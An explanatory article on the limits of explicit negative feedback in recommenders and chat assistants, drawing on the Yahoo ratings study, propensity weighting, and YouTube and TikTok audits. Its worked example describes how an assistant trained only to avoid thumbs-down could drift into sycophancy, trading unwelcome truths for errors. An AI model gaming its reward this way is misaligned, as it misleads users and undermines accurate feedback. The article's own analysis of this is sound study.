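# What Explicit Negative Feedback from Users Can and Cannot Teach an AI System

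## What the buttons are and what a press can mean

Explicit negative feedback is a deliberate act whose stated purpose is to reject an item or a reply, such as clicking thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer or choosing "Not interested", "Hide" or "Report" in the menu beside a video. A press is one act of explicit feedback, whichever button the user chooses. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which a system infers satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as skipping a video or rephrasing a question. Recommenders, which choose and order items such as videos or posts for each user, collect both kinds. So do assistants, the chat systems that companies build on large language models.

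Four difficulties limit what anyone can learn from presses. Presses are rare, so most faults don't get one. They are noisy, because people press the same button for a factual error, a dull video or by accident. They also come from atypical users at atypical moments, so the cases that get feedback differ from those that don't, a distortion called a selection effect. Finally, dislike is not the same as harm, since people reject some harmless things and enjoy some harmful ones.

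### Buttons in feeds

On YouTube's home page, a viewer can open the menu beside a video and choose "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel". After "Not interested", a "Tell us why" link offers two reasons, "I've already watched the video" and "I don't like the video". Viewers can later delete all of this feedback, as YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* explains. Reporting is a separate option for videos that a viewer thinks break the site's rules. Instagram also separates muting an account from reporting a post, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*.

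A recommender can put presses to use by learning to predict them. The social network X published code for its feed in January 2026, and PPC Land, a trade news site, described the method. For each candidate post, a model estimates the probability that this particular viewer will like it, reply to it, share it and so on, and also the probability that the viewer will mark it "not interested", mute or block its author, or report it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, negative for the unwelcome actions, and adds up the results:

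score(viewer, post) = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability that the viewer takes it)

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of a later version of the code, counts about sixty predicted actions. A like has a weight of 0.5 and a report has a weight of −234. These weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to a tally of past presses, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Suppose the model gives a viewer a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. The predicted like adds 0.05 to the score, and the predicted report subtracts about 0.02. Reports need a large weight because their probability is so small. Past presses serve as training examples from which the model learns who is likely to press which button on which posts. No part of the score measures whether a post is true or well made.

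Recommenders have far more implicit feedback than explicit feedback and could rely on it alone, but behaviour can also be misleading. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which X's feed treated outrage as interest.

### Buttons in chat assistants

ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons have changed little since its early months. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, recorded that in May 2023 a thumbs-down opened a text box with a few checkboxes, which followed a common scheme for judging assistants as helpful, honest and harmless. A user who asked for a second attempt could also mark it as better, worse or the same. By May 2024, a thumbs-down led to a list of ready-made categories.

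Pressing a feedback button on one reply also sends the company the rest of the conversation. Anthropic, which makes Claude, stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train models on it, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. OpenAI may train on the whole conversation even if the user has opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. People who have shared something private in a conversation therefore have a reason not to press the button.

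Developers usually train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one by set criteria. From many such choices developers train a reward model, which predicts human judgements. Its predictions then serve as a reward signal, a score that training pushes the assistant to raise. A thumbs-down is poorer data than a rater's choice because it usually comes without a second reply to compare or agreed criteria, and the user decided whether to judge at all. OpenAI did use ChatGPT feedback about non-factual replies to train the reward models for GPT-4, which invented facts less often than GPT-3.5. But Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI also added labelled comparisons.

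### Instruction and evidence

A press can be an instruction ("stop showing me this") or evidence about quality, and a company should handle the two differently. It can carry out the instruction for that account without knowing the reason, because viewers can hardly be mistaken about whether they want to see more of something. But they may well be mistaken about quality, and the company may use that evidence to decide what other people see.

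On Shorts, YouTube's short-video format, the buttons' roles blurred. YouTube found that viewers often used "Dislike" and "Not interested" interchangeably and tested merging the two, as VOI reported in *YouTube Tests Combining 'Dislike' and 'Not Interested' Buttons in Shorts*. In June 2026 it retired the dislike button on Shorts, on the grounds that a dislike could mean anything from "poor audio quality", which is a complaint about the video, to "not my cup of tea", which describes the viewer's taste. "Not interested", "Don't recommend this channel" and "Report" remain. YouTube now asks viewers who choose "Not interested" for specific reasons, PPC Land reported, while long videos and live streams keep their dislike button.

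Some dislikes have little to do with the video. YouTube hid public dislike counts in 2021 to reduce "dislike attacks", in which groups drive up the count on a creator's videos. Tubefilter (2026) reports that female creators received a disproportionate number of dislikes. A model trained to treat those dislikes as a measure of quality would reproduce the prejudice of the people who pressed the button.

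The scope of an instruction can be unclear. "Not interested" on a pair of bulky shoes could mean that pair, bulky shoes or all shoes. *CONREC* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba, criticises the common practice of blocking a whole category after a rejection, since it also removes things the shopper would have liked. It also warns against assuming that someone who shows no interest in an item dislikes it, since they are usually neutral.

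A thumbs-down to Claude can hardly work as a personal instruction, because Anthropic separates the feedback from the user's identity before using it and does not combine it with that person's other conversations. The press gives the company evidence, but someone who wants Claude to stop doing something has to type the request.

### What people mean when they press

Even as evidence, a press leaves the complaint open. The examples in this table are invented.

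| What the user may mean | Example | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| It is wrong | An assistant gives the wrong date for a treaty | A correct answer |
| I don't want it | A good cooking video reaches someone who never cooks | Fewer cooking videos for that person |
| It is badly written | Three paragraphs of padding hide a correct answer | Better prose |
| It is true but unwelcome | An assistant confirms that a visa has expired | Perhaps a kinder tone, but the same answer |
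| It is offensive | A post mocks the user's religion | Fewer such posts for that user, possibly for everyone |
| It is harmful | A video promotes a dangerous diet | Less exposure for everyone, including those who like it |
| Nothing | The user's thumb slipped | No change |

For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms, mostly the video app Douyin and the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu. Of these, 21 had used "Not interested", three had reported a post or user, and two had blocked someone. People said they pressed "Not interested" because a post did not interest them, was an advertisement, was poorly made, or repeated something they had seen too often. The last reason makes a press harder to interpret, since a person may press on a good post about a favourite subject just for variety.

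The researchers also matched each participant's feedback behaviours to the purposes behind them. Explicit feedback appeared in 35 of these pairings, including a few positive acts such as following a hashtag, and in 31 the purpose was to customise the feed. Fourteen of the 31 concerned relevance. Ten concerned inappropriate content, which included advertisements as well as offensive posts, so even the purpose most closely related to harm was partly about annoyance. Participants reserved blocking and reporting for strong reactions, such as to personal attacks.

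The reasons for not pressing are just as informative. Twenty participants deliberately ignored posts or swiped past them, hoping the platform would infer that they weren't interested. One used "Not interested" only for things she deeply detested. Another avoided it because she feared that many presses would keep a post from people who needed it. She treated the button as a vote, although YouTube, for example, presents the same button as a personal setting. The interviews covered 34 participants, 25 of them aged 18 to 25, so they show that these motives exist but not how common they are on any platform.

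The buttons do little to distinguish between users' motives. In *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024), 13 of 15 interviewees found the options under "Not interested" too vague to express their reason, and 12 were unhappy about not knowing whether the platform acted on the press. Users give more specific answers when the question is more specific. In *CLEAR* (2026), a recommender showed users the interests it had inferred and let them reject the wrong ones. In 41% of rejections, the user had viewed the material without any personal interest in it, and in another 29% the interest had been temporary. Those users were correcting what the system had inferred about them rather than objecting to the material.

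Datasets often lose these distinctions. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) criticises the many studies that treat any rating below a threshold as a sign of unwanted or harmful content. Its own data cover one month in 2022 on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with separate "Do not recommend" and "Report" buttons. About 29% of users gave negative feedback on at least one video. Even among those users, more than 95% flagged at most one video in a hundred, and 60% at most one in a thousand. The paper suggests that people flag so few videos because opening the menus takes effort. Chance also plays a part. Between 8% and 9% of these users flagged a video on a later viewing after not flagging it the first time. On average, they had watched it for half a second the first time and nearly eleven seconds the second. The propensity, meaning the probability that a given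 experience receives feedback at all, had changed even though the video and the person were the same.

In chat, too, some people are much more likely to press than others. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, and 76% said they had used the thumbs. That figure is a poor guide to the general public, since the survey set out to reach people who had given feedback. It also doesn't measure how many replies get a press, which would require logs. The pattern within the sample is more useful, with daily users somewhat more likely than others to have pressed. Among the 78 respondents who had given no feedback, the most common reason was not knowing that the option existed, which about 35% gave.

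Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 users of chat assistants for *Feedback by Design* and found the same lack of awareness. The five inexperienced participants either did not know they could give feedback or said that ChatGPT had never asked for it. The experienced ones tended to rephrase the request, start a new chat or finish the job themselves. Several said that it is hard to explain why a reply is wrong, and some admitted that they only glance at replies to check them, so they would miss many errors.

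### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much a press reveals under these conditions. An assistant gives 10,000 replies, of which 500 are faulty and 9,500 sound. Users press thumbs-down on 3% of the faulty replies and on 0.05% of the sound ones. That makes 15 presses on faulty replies and about 5 on sound ones, or about 20 in all. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a pressed reply is faulty:

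P(faulty | press) = (0.03 × 0.05) / (0.03 × 0.05 + 0.0005 × 0.95) ≈ 0.76

A press raises the chance that a reply is faulty from 5% to 76%, so it is strong evidence. The absence of a press is hardly evidence at all, since 485 of the roughly 9,980 replies without one are faulty, or 4.9%. More frequent pressing would not help much. If users pressed ten times as often on both kinds of reply, the chance of a fault would still be 76% for a pressed reply and would be 3.6% for an unpressed one.

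If 200 of the sound replies are correct but unwelcome, like the news about the visa, and users press on 5% of them, that adds 10 presses and brings the total to about 30. Only 15 of the 30 or so mark a fault, so the share falls from 76% to 51%, although the assistant is as accurate as before.

The effect on training could be worse than the loss of precision suggests. In this example, users press the negative-feedback button for 5% of unwelcome truths but only 3% of faulty replies. An assistant rewarded only for avoiding presses would therefore get more reward by replacing an unwelcome truth with an ordinary error. This is one way training can lead to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

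The example also makes the problem easier than it is in practice by giving every faulty reply the same 3% propensity. If users notice only obvious mistakes, all 15 useful presses may come from 100 obvious faults, while the other 400 faults draw none. Corrections for such unevenness exist, but they require some estimate of the propensities. The company also would not know any of the rates above. It would see only about 30 presses and 9,970 replies without one, which is consistent with many different numbers of faults. To estimate the number of faults, someone would have to check a random sample of all replies, including those without a press.

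## Yahoo Music: ratings people volunteer and ratings they are asked for

In 2006, researchers from Yahoo and the University of Toronto ran a check of this kind on music. LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, let listeners rate the current song from one to five stars and used the ratings to choose later songs. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012; first appeared in 2007) compares the ratings listeners volunteered this way with their ratings of random songs.

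### Ten random songs

Between 22 August and 12 September 2006, listeners in the United States could join the study by clicking a link in the player. They answered sixteen multiple-choice questions and then rated ten songs drawn at random from a pool of 1,000. They could play a thirty-second clip of each song. In total, 35,786 people took part. The main analysis covers 5,400 of them who had already rated at least ten songs from the pool in ordinary use, so each person supplied both kinds of rating.

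Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer for the random songs than for the songs people had chosen to rate. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms, 2024) describes the two distributions for a subset of 2,361 listeners. Among the volunteered ratings, one star is the most common and five stars second. For the random songs, one star is again the most common, but each higher rating is rarer than the one below it. In about 1,700 cases a participant had rated the same song both by choice and when asked, and the two ratings agreed well, so the study setting did not simply make people harsher.

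In a questionnaire, the researchers asked listeners how often they rate a song they hear, depending on how much they like it. The table compares their answers with estimates of how often such ratings existed. For the five-star estimate, for example, the researchers took 400 participants and calculated how often a listener had volunteered a five-star rating for a song in the pool. They then divided this by the share of random songs that got five stars. The five opinions correspond only approximately to the five star values.

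| Opinion of the song | Listeners who say they rate such songs "very often" | Stars | Estimated chance that the listener had rated the song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 77.6% | 1 | 1.4% |
| Don't like | 64.2% | 2 | 1.1% |
| Neutral | 36.5% | 3 | 2.7% |
| Like | 72.6% | 4 | 6.3% |
| Love | 93.9% | 5 | 22.5% |

Listeners said they were least likely to rate songs they felt neutral about. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, call this an apathy effect and attribute it to LaunchCast's design. Rating was the only way to influence which songs played, so listeners had good reason to rate songs they loved or hated but none to rate the others.

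The estimated chances differ from the questionnaire answers, with a five-star song about 16 times as likely as a one-star song to have a rating. The questionnaire covered songs that a listener hears, whereas the estimates cover the whole pool. LaunchCast favoured songs that suited the listener's earlier ratings, so many listeners probably never heard the songs they would have hated. Listeners may also have overstated how often they rate songs. Whether people encounter an item matters for any button that collects complaints, because the propensity is the chance that someone comes across an item multiplied by the chance that they then respond. A recommender that gets better at avoiding disliked items will therefore also receive fewer complaints about them.

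### Missing not at random

Data are missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for the recorded data. If a computer fault deleted a random tenth of the ratings, the rest would still be a fair sample. If listeners stopped rating after giving several low ratings, the gaps would depend on ratings that Yahoo could see, so a statistician could correct for them. But when a listener leaves a song unrated because it made no impression, the gap depends on an opinion that Yahoo never recorded.

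In the questionnaire, about 65% of listeners said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. Marlin and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two distributions would not prove this on its own, because a richer model might explain the missing ratings using the recorded ones. Together, the difference and the listeners' answers are strong evidence that opinion affects which songs people rate.

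Ignoring the problem can make a recommender inaccurate and hide its errors. Marlin and colleagues imagine a dataset that contains only five-star ratings. A model trained on it learns to predict five stars for everything. If developers test the model on other ratings from the same dataset, it makes no errors, even if every unrated item deserves one star. YouTube's ratings were fairly close to this in 2009, when about 90% were five stars.

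The same effect appears in the Yahoo data, but it is milder. A model that ignored why ratings were missing mispredicted listeners' ratings of random songs by 1.21 stars on average, while one that used the estimated propensities was off by 0.71. But in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, Marlin and Zemel (2009) tested similar models on volunteered ratings and found that the uncorrected model predicted better. A company that tests only on volunteered ratings could therefore choose the worse model for recommending songs that people have not yet rated.

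### Inverse propensity weighting

Survey researchers often correct for uneven response by giving more weight to answers from people who were unlikely to reply. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied this method, inverse propensity weighting, to recommenders. It divides the value for each rated item by the propensity of that rating:

estimated average = (1 / number of all items) × Σ (value for a rated item ÷ its propensity)

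The sum covers only rated items. The value can be anything a rating reveals, such as whether the user liked a song or how far off a model's prediction was.

Suppose a user hears 1,000 songs and likes 100 of them. The user rates half of the liked songs and 5% of the disliked ones, which makes 50 favourable ratings and 45 unfavourable ones. About 53% of the ratings are favourable, although the user liked only 10% of the songs. Weighting each rating by the inverse of the probability that the user would rate the song corrects this. The weight is 1/0.5 = 2 for a liked song and 1/0.05 = 20 for a disliked one. The favourable ratings then represent 50 × 2 = 100 songs and the unfavourable ones 45 × 20 = 900, so the estimated share of liked songs is 10%.

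The method works because the weights make up for missing ratings. A disliked song has one chance in twenty of entering the sum and counts twenty times if it does, so on average it counts once. The estimate is right on average as long as the propensities are correct and none is zero. Developers can use the same weights in training, so that errors on the kinds of items people rarely rate count for more.

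Schnabel and colleagues used the weights to train a standard recommender model on the Yahoo data, and its average error on random songs fell from 1.15 stars to 0.81. They also asked 290 online workers to shop for a coat in a simulated store and then rate coats they had looked at as well as random ones. On this new dataset, the error fell only from 0.92 to 0.86. The researchers had used some random-song ratings to help estimate the propensities for Yahoo, but for the coats they relied on recorded features such as the shopper's age and the coat's colour. That may explain part of the difference, though the two datasets differ in many other ways.

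### When the weights fail

The example assumed that someone knows the propensities, but the ratings alone do not reveal them. Suppose an analyst believes that the user rates 10% of liked songs and 9% of disliked ones. The 50 favourable ratings then stand for 500 songs, and the 45 unfavourable ones also stand for 500. These add up to the correct total of 1,000, but the analyst wrongly concludes that the user likes half of all songs, and nothing in the 95 ratings reveals the error.

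A company can estimate propensities from a small sample of ratings for randomly chosen songs. If a user likes about 10% of randomly chosen songs, and has volunteered favourable ratings for 5% of all songs, then the propensity for liked songs is 0.05/0.10, or one half. Schnabel and colleagues set aside 5% of Yahoo's random-song ratings, about 2,700, to make this estimate. A sample that small has too few ratings per listener to learn individual tastes, but enough overall to estimate one propensity for each star value. The company can then learn individual tastes from the much larger number of volunteered ratings.

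In simulations, Schnabel and colleagues found that weighting the ratings never did worse than leaving them unweighted, even with poor estimates of the propensities. But the simulated users' decision to rate depended only on the star value, as the correction assumed, so the simulations tested the effect of small samples but not of a wrong assumption about why people rate. *Reconsidering Learning Objectives in Unbiased Recommendation with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) argues that the true propensities are often impossible to know outside experiments.

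Propensities near zero can make estimates vary widely, even when the propensities are correct. Suppose the user rates only one disliked song in a thousand, so that each such rating has a weight of 1,000. There is a 41% chance that the user rates none of the 900 disliked songs, which makes the estimated number of disliked songs zero. One rating makes the estimate 1,000, and two make it 2,000. These estimates average 900, but a company usually has only one of them. Schnabel and colleagues point out that overestimating small propensities can help, because it reduces the largest weights and makes the estimate more stable, though it adds some bias.

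Weighting cannot correct for people who never rate, because their propensity is zero and their opinions never enter the sum. The method needs every rating to have some chance of appearing, a condition called positivity. Researchers can build positivity into a simulation, as *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* (2026) does with users who tend to rate only what they strongly like or dislike. It may not hold on a real service. Some users of chat assistants, for instance, do not know that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons exist. When positivity fails, an analyst has to assume that people who never rate resemble those who do.

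The Yahoo study could not test that assumption because only its songs were chosen at random. The participants had all clicked a link, and the 5,400 in the main sample had each already rated at least ten of the songs. According to *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* (2018), the most active listener in the released dataset had rated about 650 of the 1,000 songs and the least active had rated ten. An unweighted analysis therefore gives the most active listener about 65 times as much influence as the least active.

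### Rating the same thing again

Weighting also takes each rating at face value, yet people often change their ratings when they rate the same thing again. *Neuroscientific User Models* (2018) describes a 2016 experiment in which 67 people watched trailers for films and television shows and rated five of them in each of five consecutive rounds. They gave a trailer the same rating every time in only 35% of cases. In 50% they used two different ratings, and in 15% three or more. Their tastes can hardly have changed that quickly. The figures do not measure the size of the changes, and moving between four and five stars matters much less than moving between one and five.

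*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) attributes some of this noise to circumstances such as the viewer's mood or company, and some to the difficulty of turning an experience into stars. If these errors are as likely to raise a rating as to lower it, they largely cancel out in an average over many ratings. Other errors push ratings in one direction, as when a site displays its own prediction and people's ratings move towards it. Weighting corrects neither kind of error and can magnify a single mistake. In the invented example, one accidental low rating would count as twenty disliked songs.

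### Selection in recent work

Researchers still use the Yahoo ratings to test new methods. *BPL* (2025) trained models on the volunteered ratings, tested them on the random songs, and found that existing training strategies have trouble keeping errors low across all pairs of listeners and songs. One reason may be that the star value explains only part of why people rate. *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (2026) describes a combined effect of rating and popularity. Popular items attract most of the ratings and most of the high ones, so correcting for the star value alone leaves some of the distortion. *PUID* (2026) addresses causes missing from the company's records. For instance, a friend's recommendation might lead someone both to watch a film and to rate it kindly.

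The hardest gaps in negative feedback to interpret are items that a user never responded to. Many recommenders need examples of rejection for training and have too few presses, so developers label some of these items as unwanted. Rajpal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Before Sampling*, point out that the user may never have seen them. At the software company Intuit, they started with customers who had received an offer and had not bought the product within 30 days. From these cases they derived rules about which kinds of customer seldom buy which product, and used the rules to choose negative examples among products that customers had not been offered. Training with these examples scored 12.5% higher than training with randomly chosen ones on a standard measure of how well a model picks out buyers. The method deals with exposure, but failing to buy is still a weaker sign of dislike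 than a press, since a customer may like a product and be unable to afford it.

Companies can also ask users for ratings, as Yahoo did. From March 2023 to May 2024, the film recommendation site MovieLens asked members on its homepage how they would rate films they had not seen. Chen and colleagues compared these guesses with the ratings members later gave. The guesses correlated at 0.69 with the later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and at most 0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained. Adding the guesses to all the automatic predictions cut the mean squared error by 26%. People evidently know things about their own taste that their past behaviour does not reveal. However, the trained recommenders did as well as the guesses or better on old films with many ratings.

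Members left 98.8% of the 3.0 million prompts unanswered. They made 26,020 guesses, but only 551, from 277 people, led to a later rating that the researchers could use. After the researchers reweighted the guesses to account for members being more likely to go on to rate some films than others, people still predicted their own ratings better than the recommenders did. The reweighting corrects for which films were rated by members who answered, so it cannot show whether those who ignored the prompt would have predicted their own ratings equally well.

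## YouTube and TikTok: whether rejecting a video changes the feed

Someone who rejects a recommended video usually expects to see fewer like it. Outside researchers can test this with an audit, in which they take known actions on a platform and record what it recommends next. Two audits of YouTube, using data from December 2021 to August 2022, got very different results for the "Not interested" button. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that the button prevented about 11% of unwanted recommendations. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that it removed 88% of videos on an unwanted topic from the homepage.

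### Mozilla's volunteers

For its *Quantitative study*, Mozilla asked YouTube users to install a browser extension, which randomly assigned the 22,722 volunteers to six groups. Five groups got a "Stop Recommending" button on videos and recommendations. In four of these, clicking the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history, depending on the group. In the fifth, a control group, the button did nothing. The sixth group did not get the button.

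For each video that a volunteer rejected, the researchers looked at what YouTube recommended to that person afterwards and counted the videos that were too similar to the rejected one. Research assistants judged 44,434 pairs of rejected and recommended videos by hand. According to Mozilla's article on the method, two videos could be similar in subject, in political or social opinion, in the controversy they covered or in the kind of undesirable content they contained. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* describes a volunteer who rejected a Fox News clip about Justin Trudeau and later got a clip from the same programme about transgender people, which Mozilla counted as a bad recommendation.

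In Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, "Not interested" prevented 11% of bad recommendations compared with the control group, where "bad" means too similar to a video the user had rejected. A dislike prevented 12%, removing the video from the watch history 29%, and "Don't recommend channel" 43%. Mozilla estimated that about 2.3% of later recommendations in the control group were bad. Out of the next 1,000 recommendations, about 23 would therefore be bad without any feedback, 20 after "Not interested" and 13 after "Don't recommend channel". These counts are rough because Mozilla calculated the percentages from hand-judged pairs, which included an unusually large share of likely matches. Few people would notice the difference between 23 and 20, which fits Mozilla's survey of 2,758 people, many of whom felt that the controls changed nothing.

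YouTube objected that Mozilla had misunderstood the buttons. In a statement reported by 9to5Google, YouTube said its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. Mozilla had already acknowledged that one press need not suppress every later video on a topic. Some of the recommendations that Mozilla counted as bad may therefore be ones that YouTube meant to keep.

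"Don't recommend channel" allows a stricter test because its meaning is clear. In the control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video, compared with 0.1% in the group whose button sent "Don't recommend channel". The request evidently worked most of the time, but a viewer would expect zero. Some volunteers may have returned to the channel through a search, giving YouTube a reason to recommend it again, though Mozilla doubted that this explained every case.

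### Forty rejections in a row

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used automated accounts instead of volunteers. They ran 140 accounts in August 2022, 139 of them successfully. Each account first watched 40 videos, for up to half an hour each, on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the American political left or the American political right. It then repeated a single action 40 times. Accounts assigned the "Not interested" action loaded the homepage, pressed the button on the first video from a channel on the researchers' list for that topic, and refreshed the page. If the homepage showed no such video, they only refreshed, so each account pressed the button at most 40 times.

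The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and the top ten beside a playing video, before and after the 40 actions. With "Not interested", the alt-right share of the homepage fell from 18% to zero, the antitheist share from 42% to 2%, the political right share from 26% to 2%, and the political left share from 28% to 10%. The four relative reductions average 88%. On accounts that only refreshed the page, the topic's share rose by 32% on average, so the topics were not fading on their own.

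The table shows these results alongside Mozilla's. Liu and colleagues tested dislikes separately on videos the account had already watched and on newly recommended ones.

| Control | Mozilla: bad recommendations prevented | Liu and colleagues: change in the topic's share of the homepage | Liu and colleagues: change beside a playing video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | −88% | −9% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | −49% | −2% |
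| Remove from watch history | 29% | −77% | −20% |
| Dislike, watched video | 12% (any video) | −45% | +24% |
| Dislike, recommended video | 12% (any video) | −30% | −17% |

Each combination of button and topic had five accounts with ten recommendations each, so 2% is a single video. Small differences between the buttons therefore mean little. But the antitheist accounts went from 21 antitheist videos to one, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Only "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" produced statistically significant reductions on the homepage for all four topics.

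None of the changes in recommendations beside a playing video was statistically significant. The researchers loaded the same video for every measurement, and it was about the rejected topic. YouTube may reasonably have treated that video as a better guide to the viewer's current interest than earlier rejections. Liu and colleagues compare their result with an earlier audit by Tomlein and colleagues, in which recommendations of conspiracy videos beside the player fell. That audit measured them first beside a video promoting a conspiracy theory and later beside one debunking it, so the change of video may have caused the fall. Liu and colleagues advise people who want to escape a topic to stop opening videos about it, because no button will clear the recommendations beside those videos.

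### Why the two audits disagree

Mozilla's overall figures combine the homepage with the list beside the player, where Liu and colleagues found almost no effect. Combining them can explain only part of the gap between the two studies. If half of all unwanted recommendations appeared beside the player and the button did nothing there, an 88% reduction on the homepage would still be a 44% reduction overall, four times what Mozilla found. Mozilla also analysed the homepage separately and found the controls only slightly more effective there.

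The two audits also define "similar" differently. Liu and colleagues classified recommendations by channel, so a music video on an alt-right channel would count as alt-right. Mozilla's assistants compared individual videos. But if "Not interested" removed nearly all of a topic, it should also remove most close matches to a rejected video, since they would usually belong to the same topic. The audits' results for "Don't recommend channel" are also close, at 43% and 49%. To explain the gap in the "Not interested" results, the difference in definition would have to affect that button's results greatly and the other's hardly at all.

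The number of presses is a better explanation for the gap. The 6,147 volunteers who used Mozilla's button rejected 30,314 videos, or about five each over a period of up to seven months, and probably on several subjects. The automated accounts could press 40 times on one topic, and their whole run took less than six hours on average. If each "Not interested" removed 5% of what remained of a topic, a figure chosen only for illustration, two presses on the same topic would remove about 10% and 40 would remove 87%. A button with a small effect per press could produce both Mozilla's 11% and the 88% that Liu and colleagues found.

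"Don't recommend channel" would behave differently, because the first press already removes a whole channel and later presses can only remove others one at a time. The data fit this explanation. After repeated use of that button, rejected channels made up at most 2% of the homepage, while other channels on the same topic still made up between 16% and 24%. After repeated use of "Not interested", those other channels made up only between zero and 10%, so that button apparently taught YouTube something about the topic.

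Neither audit varied the number of presses, so this remains a hypothesis. The accounts also differed from the volunteers in that they stopped watching the topic once they began rejecting it. Mozilla's volunteers could reject a video and later watch a similar one, and Mozilla accepts that such viewing might justify further recommendations. Liu and colleagues add that volunteers could use YouTube's own buttons alongside Mozilla's, which would make differences between the groups harder to detect. A better test would give identical accounts different treatments and let some return to the topic afterwards.

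### Rejecting and skipping on TikTok

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran a test of this kind on TikTok's "For You" page, which learns largely from what people watch. They recorded the messages the app sent to TikTok while one account watched and skipped videos, then sent the same messages on behalf of new accounts. This gave each new account, or clone, the original's viewing history without it having watched anything. In a trial, four clones received about as many cooking videos as the original account and considerably more than accounts without a history.

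The experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic. Each run had three phases of 200 videos. In the first phase, an account watched 25 videos from a search on the topic, then scrolled through its feed, watching videos on the topic and skipping the rest. The topic soon took up 44.5% of the feed for cooking and betting and 38% for fitness. On accounts that skipped everything, the figures were 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% for the other two. The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo classified the videos from their descriptions and hashtags. It agreed with a majority of human raters about 94% to 96% of the time but missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the true share of cooking was probably higher.

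In the second phase, two clones skipped every video within two seconds, while two others watched each video on the topic in full and then marked it "Not interested". TikTok normally treats a full viewing as a sign of interest, so the rejection had to outweigh that signal.

Before the main runs, a smaller test on cooking compared these two strategies with continuing to watch. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped, and 4.75% for those that marked the videos "Not interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from that of accounts with no history of watching cooking videos. That was 19 videos across two accounts, so clearing the topic on TikTok took only about ten presses per account, far fewer than 40.

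The main runs were less consistent, as the table shows. A run counts only if the difference was statistically significant at the 99% level.

| Topic | Rejecting reduced the topic more than skipping | Topic returned after skipping | Topic returned after rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

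Explicit rejection worked better than skipping in ten of the 15 runs, and in several of the others skipping worked about as well. Skipping takes no effort, whereas choosing "Not interested" requires long-pressing the video or opening the "Share" menu, where few people would think to look for it. A viewer who only skips may therefore get much of the benefit, though less reliably.

Real users may get different results. The automated accounts rejected every video on the topic that the classifier caught, and few people are that persistent. The accounts also had no other interests, while a person tired of cooking would probably find something else to watch, which would push cooking out of the feed faster. Kaplan and colleagues add that a measurable reduction may still fall short of what a user expects from the button.

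Audit results can also become outdated. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments after three years and found considerably different results. Data that TikTok supplied under European privacy law suggested that the recommender may ignore explicit actions in some audit set-ups. If an audit finds that rejecting videos has no effect, the reason may therefore be that its rejections were not registered. This concern applies less to the TikTok experiment with clones, where rejection had a clear effect.

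### When an account watches the topic again

In the third phase, one account from each pair kept skipping or rejecting videos on the topic, while the other went back to watching all of them. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when the second account received significantly more of the topic than the first. This happened in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after explicit rejection.

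Kaplan and colleagues describe this as what happens once accounts "cease to indicate disinterest". But these accounts also watched every video they identified as being on the topic, so the experiment does not show that rejections wear off by themselves. The test for a relapse compares an account that watches with one that still skips or rejects, and does not require the topic to regain its earlier share. Any recommender that learns from viewing would tend to show some difference between the two accounts.

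Many users would welcome the return of a topic they had rejected. Someone may reject cooking videos during a diet and enjoy them again a year later. If the old rejection outweighed everything they did afterwards, they would have to find and undo a choice they might have forgotten. On this view, TikTok was right to respond to the new behaviour, and its response was fairly cautious, since the topic returned in only a third of the runs after explicit rejection.

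Someone trying to stop gambling, by contrast, may reject betting videos because they find them hard to resist, so watching one is the lapse they wanted to prevent. A recommender that treats the lapse as a change of mind makes another lapse more likely. The account's activity looks the same whether the user has lapsed or changed their mind, and tests with automated accounts can't show which happened because those accounts have no wishes.

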